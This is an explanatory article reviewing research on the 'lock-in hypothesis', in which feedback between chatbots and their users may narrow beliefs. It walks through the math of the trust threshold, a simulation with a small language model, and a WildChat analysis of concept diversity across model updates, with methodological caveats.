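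Suppose 100 residents each hold one unit of confidence in their belief. The chatbot counts each resident's report at 0.12 of its stated confidence, so it gains 100 × 0.12 = 12 units. Each resident counts the chatbot's confidence at the same rate and gets back 12 × 0.12 = 1.44 units. Every round trip multiplies the returned confidence by 1.44, so after ten it has grown to 38 units. If both rates were 0.08, the multiplier would be 0.64, and only 0.01 units would be left after ten round trips.

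Real measurements keep arriving too, but they add to confidence at a steady rate. An echo that grows by multiplication eventually swamps them, after which new evidence barely moves anyone. This happens when

(N − 1) × people's trust in the model × the model's trust in people > 1

Beliefs converge on the truth below this threshold, and the probability that they do is zero above it. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values. The group found the truth at 0.9, moved toward it but became overconfident at 1.0, and settled on a wrong number in every run at 1.1.

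"Wrong" here means only that the group never reaches the exact answer. The theorem does not establish the size of the error, which could be small if early measurements from many people average out. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give less weight to each voice as a group grows. If the chatbot divides a fixed total amount of trust among its users, the number of users no longer affects the condition, and lock-in requires that total multiplied by people's trust in the chatbot to exceed 1. Fact-checking and information that the model gets from elsewhere also work against lock-in.

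The model concerns beliefs about something that has a right answer. It is less clear whether it applies to preferences, because a preference for an honest council is not an estimate that more measurements could correct. A population could lock in a false belief that the council is honest, and therefore demand fewer audits, without caring any less about honesty.

Other theorists have since found similar thresholds. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from their neighbours and from an AI system trained on the population's beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across different social networks. Separate systems for particular places or topics reliably improve learning. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) finds that errors die out only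 if a single amplification factor stays below one. In these models, feedback can be harmful under some conditions, but none of the studies measures whether those conditions hold.

### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation that used conversations instead of equations. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of a view. The same model played an authority that could see the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views. The simulation covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier.

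On all four topics, the group's opinions lost most of their diversity and ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the run about Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they clustered tightly around 0.9.

The instructions may have produced much of this. They described the authority as an expert, specified how far the simulated people should trust it, and required them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which left little room for a position between the two sides. The participants were also all copies of one language model, so they would tend to find the same arguments convincing. A useful comparison would be an authority that couldn't see the group's opinions, because any convergence then couldn't come from feedback.

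Groups that include people may behave differently from groups made up only of AI. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced diversity and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed networks end up less polarised. Personalisation could also preserve differences. In a simulation of 100 authors, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (a 2026 paper on writing style) found about three times as much diversity when the model adapted fully to each author as when it adapted only to the group. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation just shrinks the echo chamber to a single user. Personalisation might still protect the variety of views in a population, even if each person became more stubborn.

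### Did model updates narrow what people talk about?

The last part of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses real conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected through a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. It covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if people and models reinforce each other's ideas, users' messages should become less diverse, and diversity should fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

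They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis kept the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. For any two concepts, they found the smallest branch that contains both, and calculated

diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree ÷ size of that branch]) ÷ log(size of tree)

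Diversity ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. For example, if every pair in a tree of 10,000 concepts shares a branch of 100, the ratio of tree size to branch size is 100. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 2 and that of the tree size is 4, so diversity is 1 − 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

The researchers looked for an effect of updates using a regression kink design, which fits one curve before a date and another after it, and tests whether the slope changes at that date. Most other influences, such as the gradual spread of chatbots, should not change a trend's slope on the exact day a website switches versions.

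On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three updates with enough data. Other results are mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that users may have divided tasks between the two models, but doubt that this explains the difference.

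The results also depend on the choice of measure. The table gives p-values for the last GPT-3.5 update and for a separate analysis of the heaviest 1% of users, which followed the same people across updates.

| Measure of diversity | Last GPT-3.5 update | Heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, value-related concepts | Below 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Main measure, all concepts | Below 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Main measure, repeated templates removed | 0.15 | 0.35 |
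| Depth in the tree | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics | 0.06, towards more diversity | 0.04 |
| Difference between conversations | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Among the heaviest users, all six estimates point towards less diversity. Only two are significant at the 5% level, the main measure not among them, and neither would remain significant after a correction for six tests.

That analysis matters because WildChat's users kept changing. If a new version attracted programmers and drove away people who liked to discuss religion, the pooled messages would become less diverse even if no individual had changed. Following the same people helps, but the main measure is then based on only 181 unusually keen users. GPT-4 data are also missing for four months of the year.

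Even if the bend is real, the feedback loop may not have caused it. A new version may write longer answers, refuse more requests or handle code better, and any of these changes could affect what people ask. Attributing the bend to feedback requires assuming that the new version had absorbed its users' opinions, and the dataset doesn't record what went into its training. Qiu and colleagues concede that they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and call the evidence preliminary.

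Topic diversity is also a poor measure of value diversity. If the breakfast reader and her neighbour both start asking ChatGPT about council audits, their concepts converge, even if she wants an audit and he thinks audits waste money. People in a town could also keep discussing a hundred subjects while their opinions on each became uniform. A better measure would record the position expressed in each message.

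Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such a trial could show whether particular answers narrow a user's ideas. It would not test the feedback loop between users and the model, because every participant would still be talking to a model that learns from everyone else. To test the loop, a developer would have to run several copies of a chatbot, each serving a different group of towns, then retrain some copies only on conversations from their own towns and use no user data to train the others. The sample size would be the number of copies, not the number of users.
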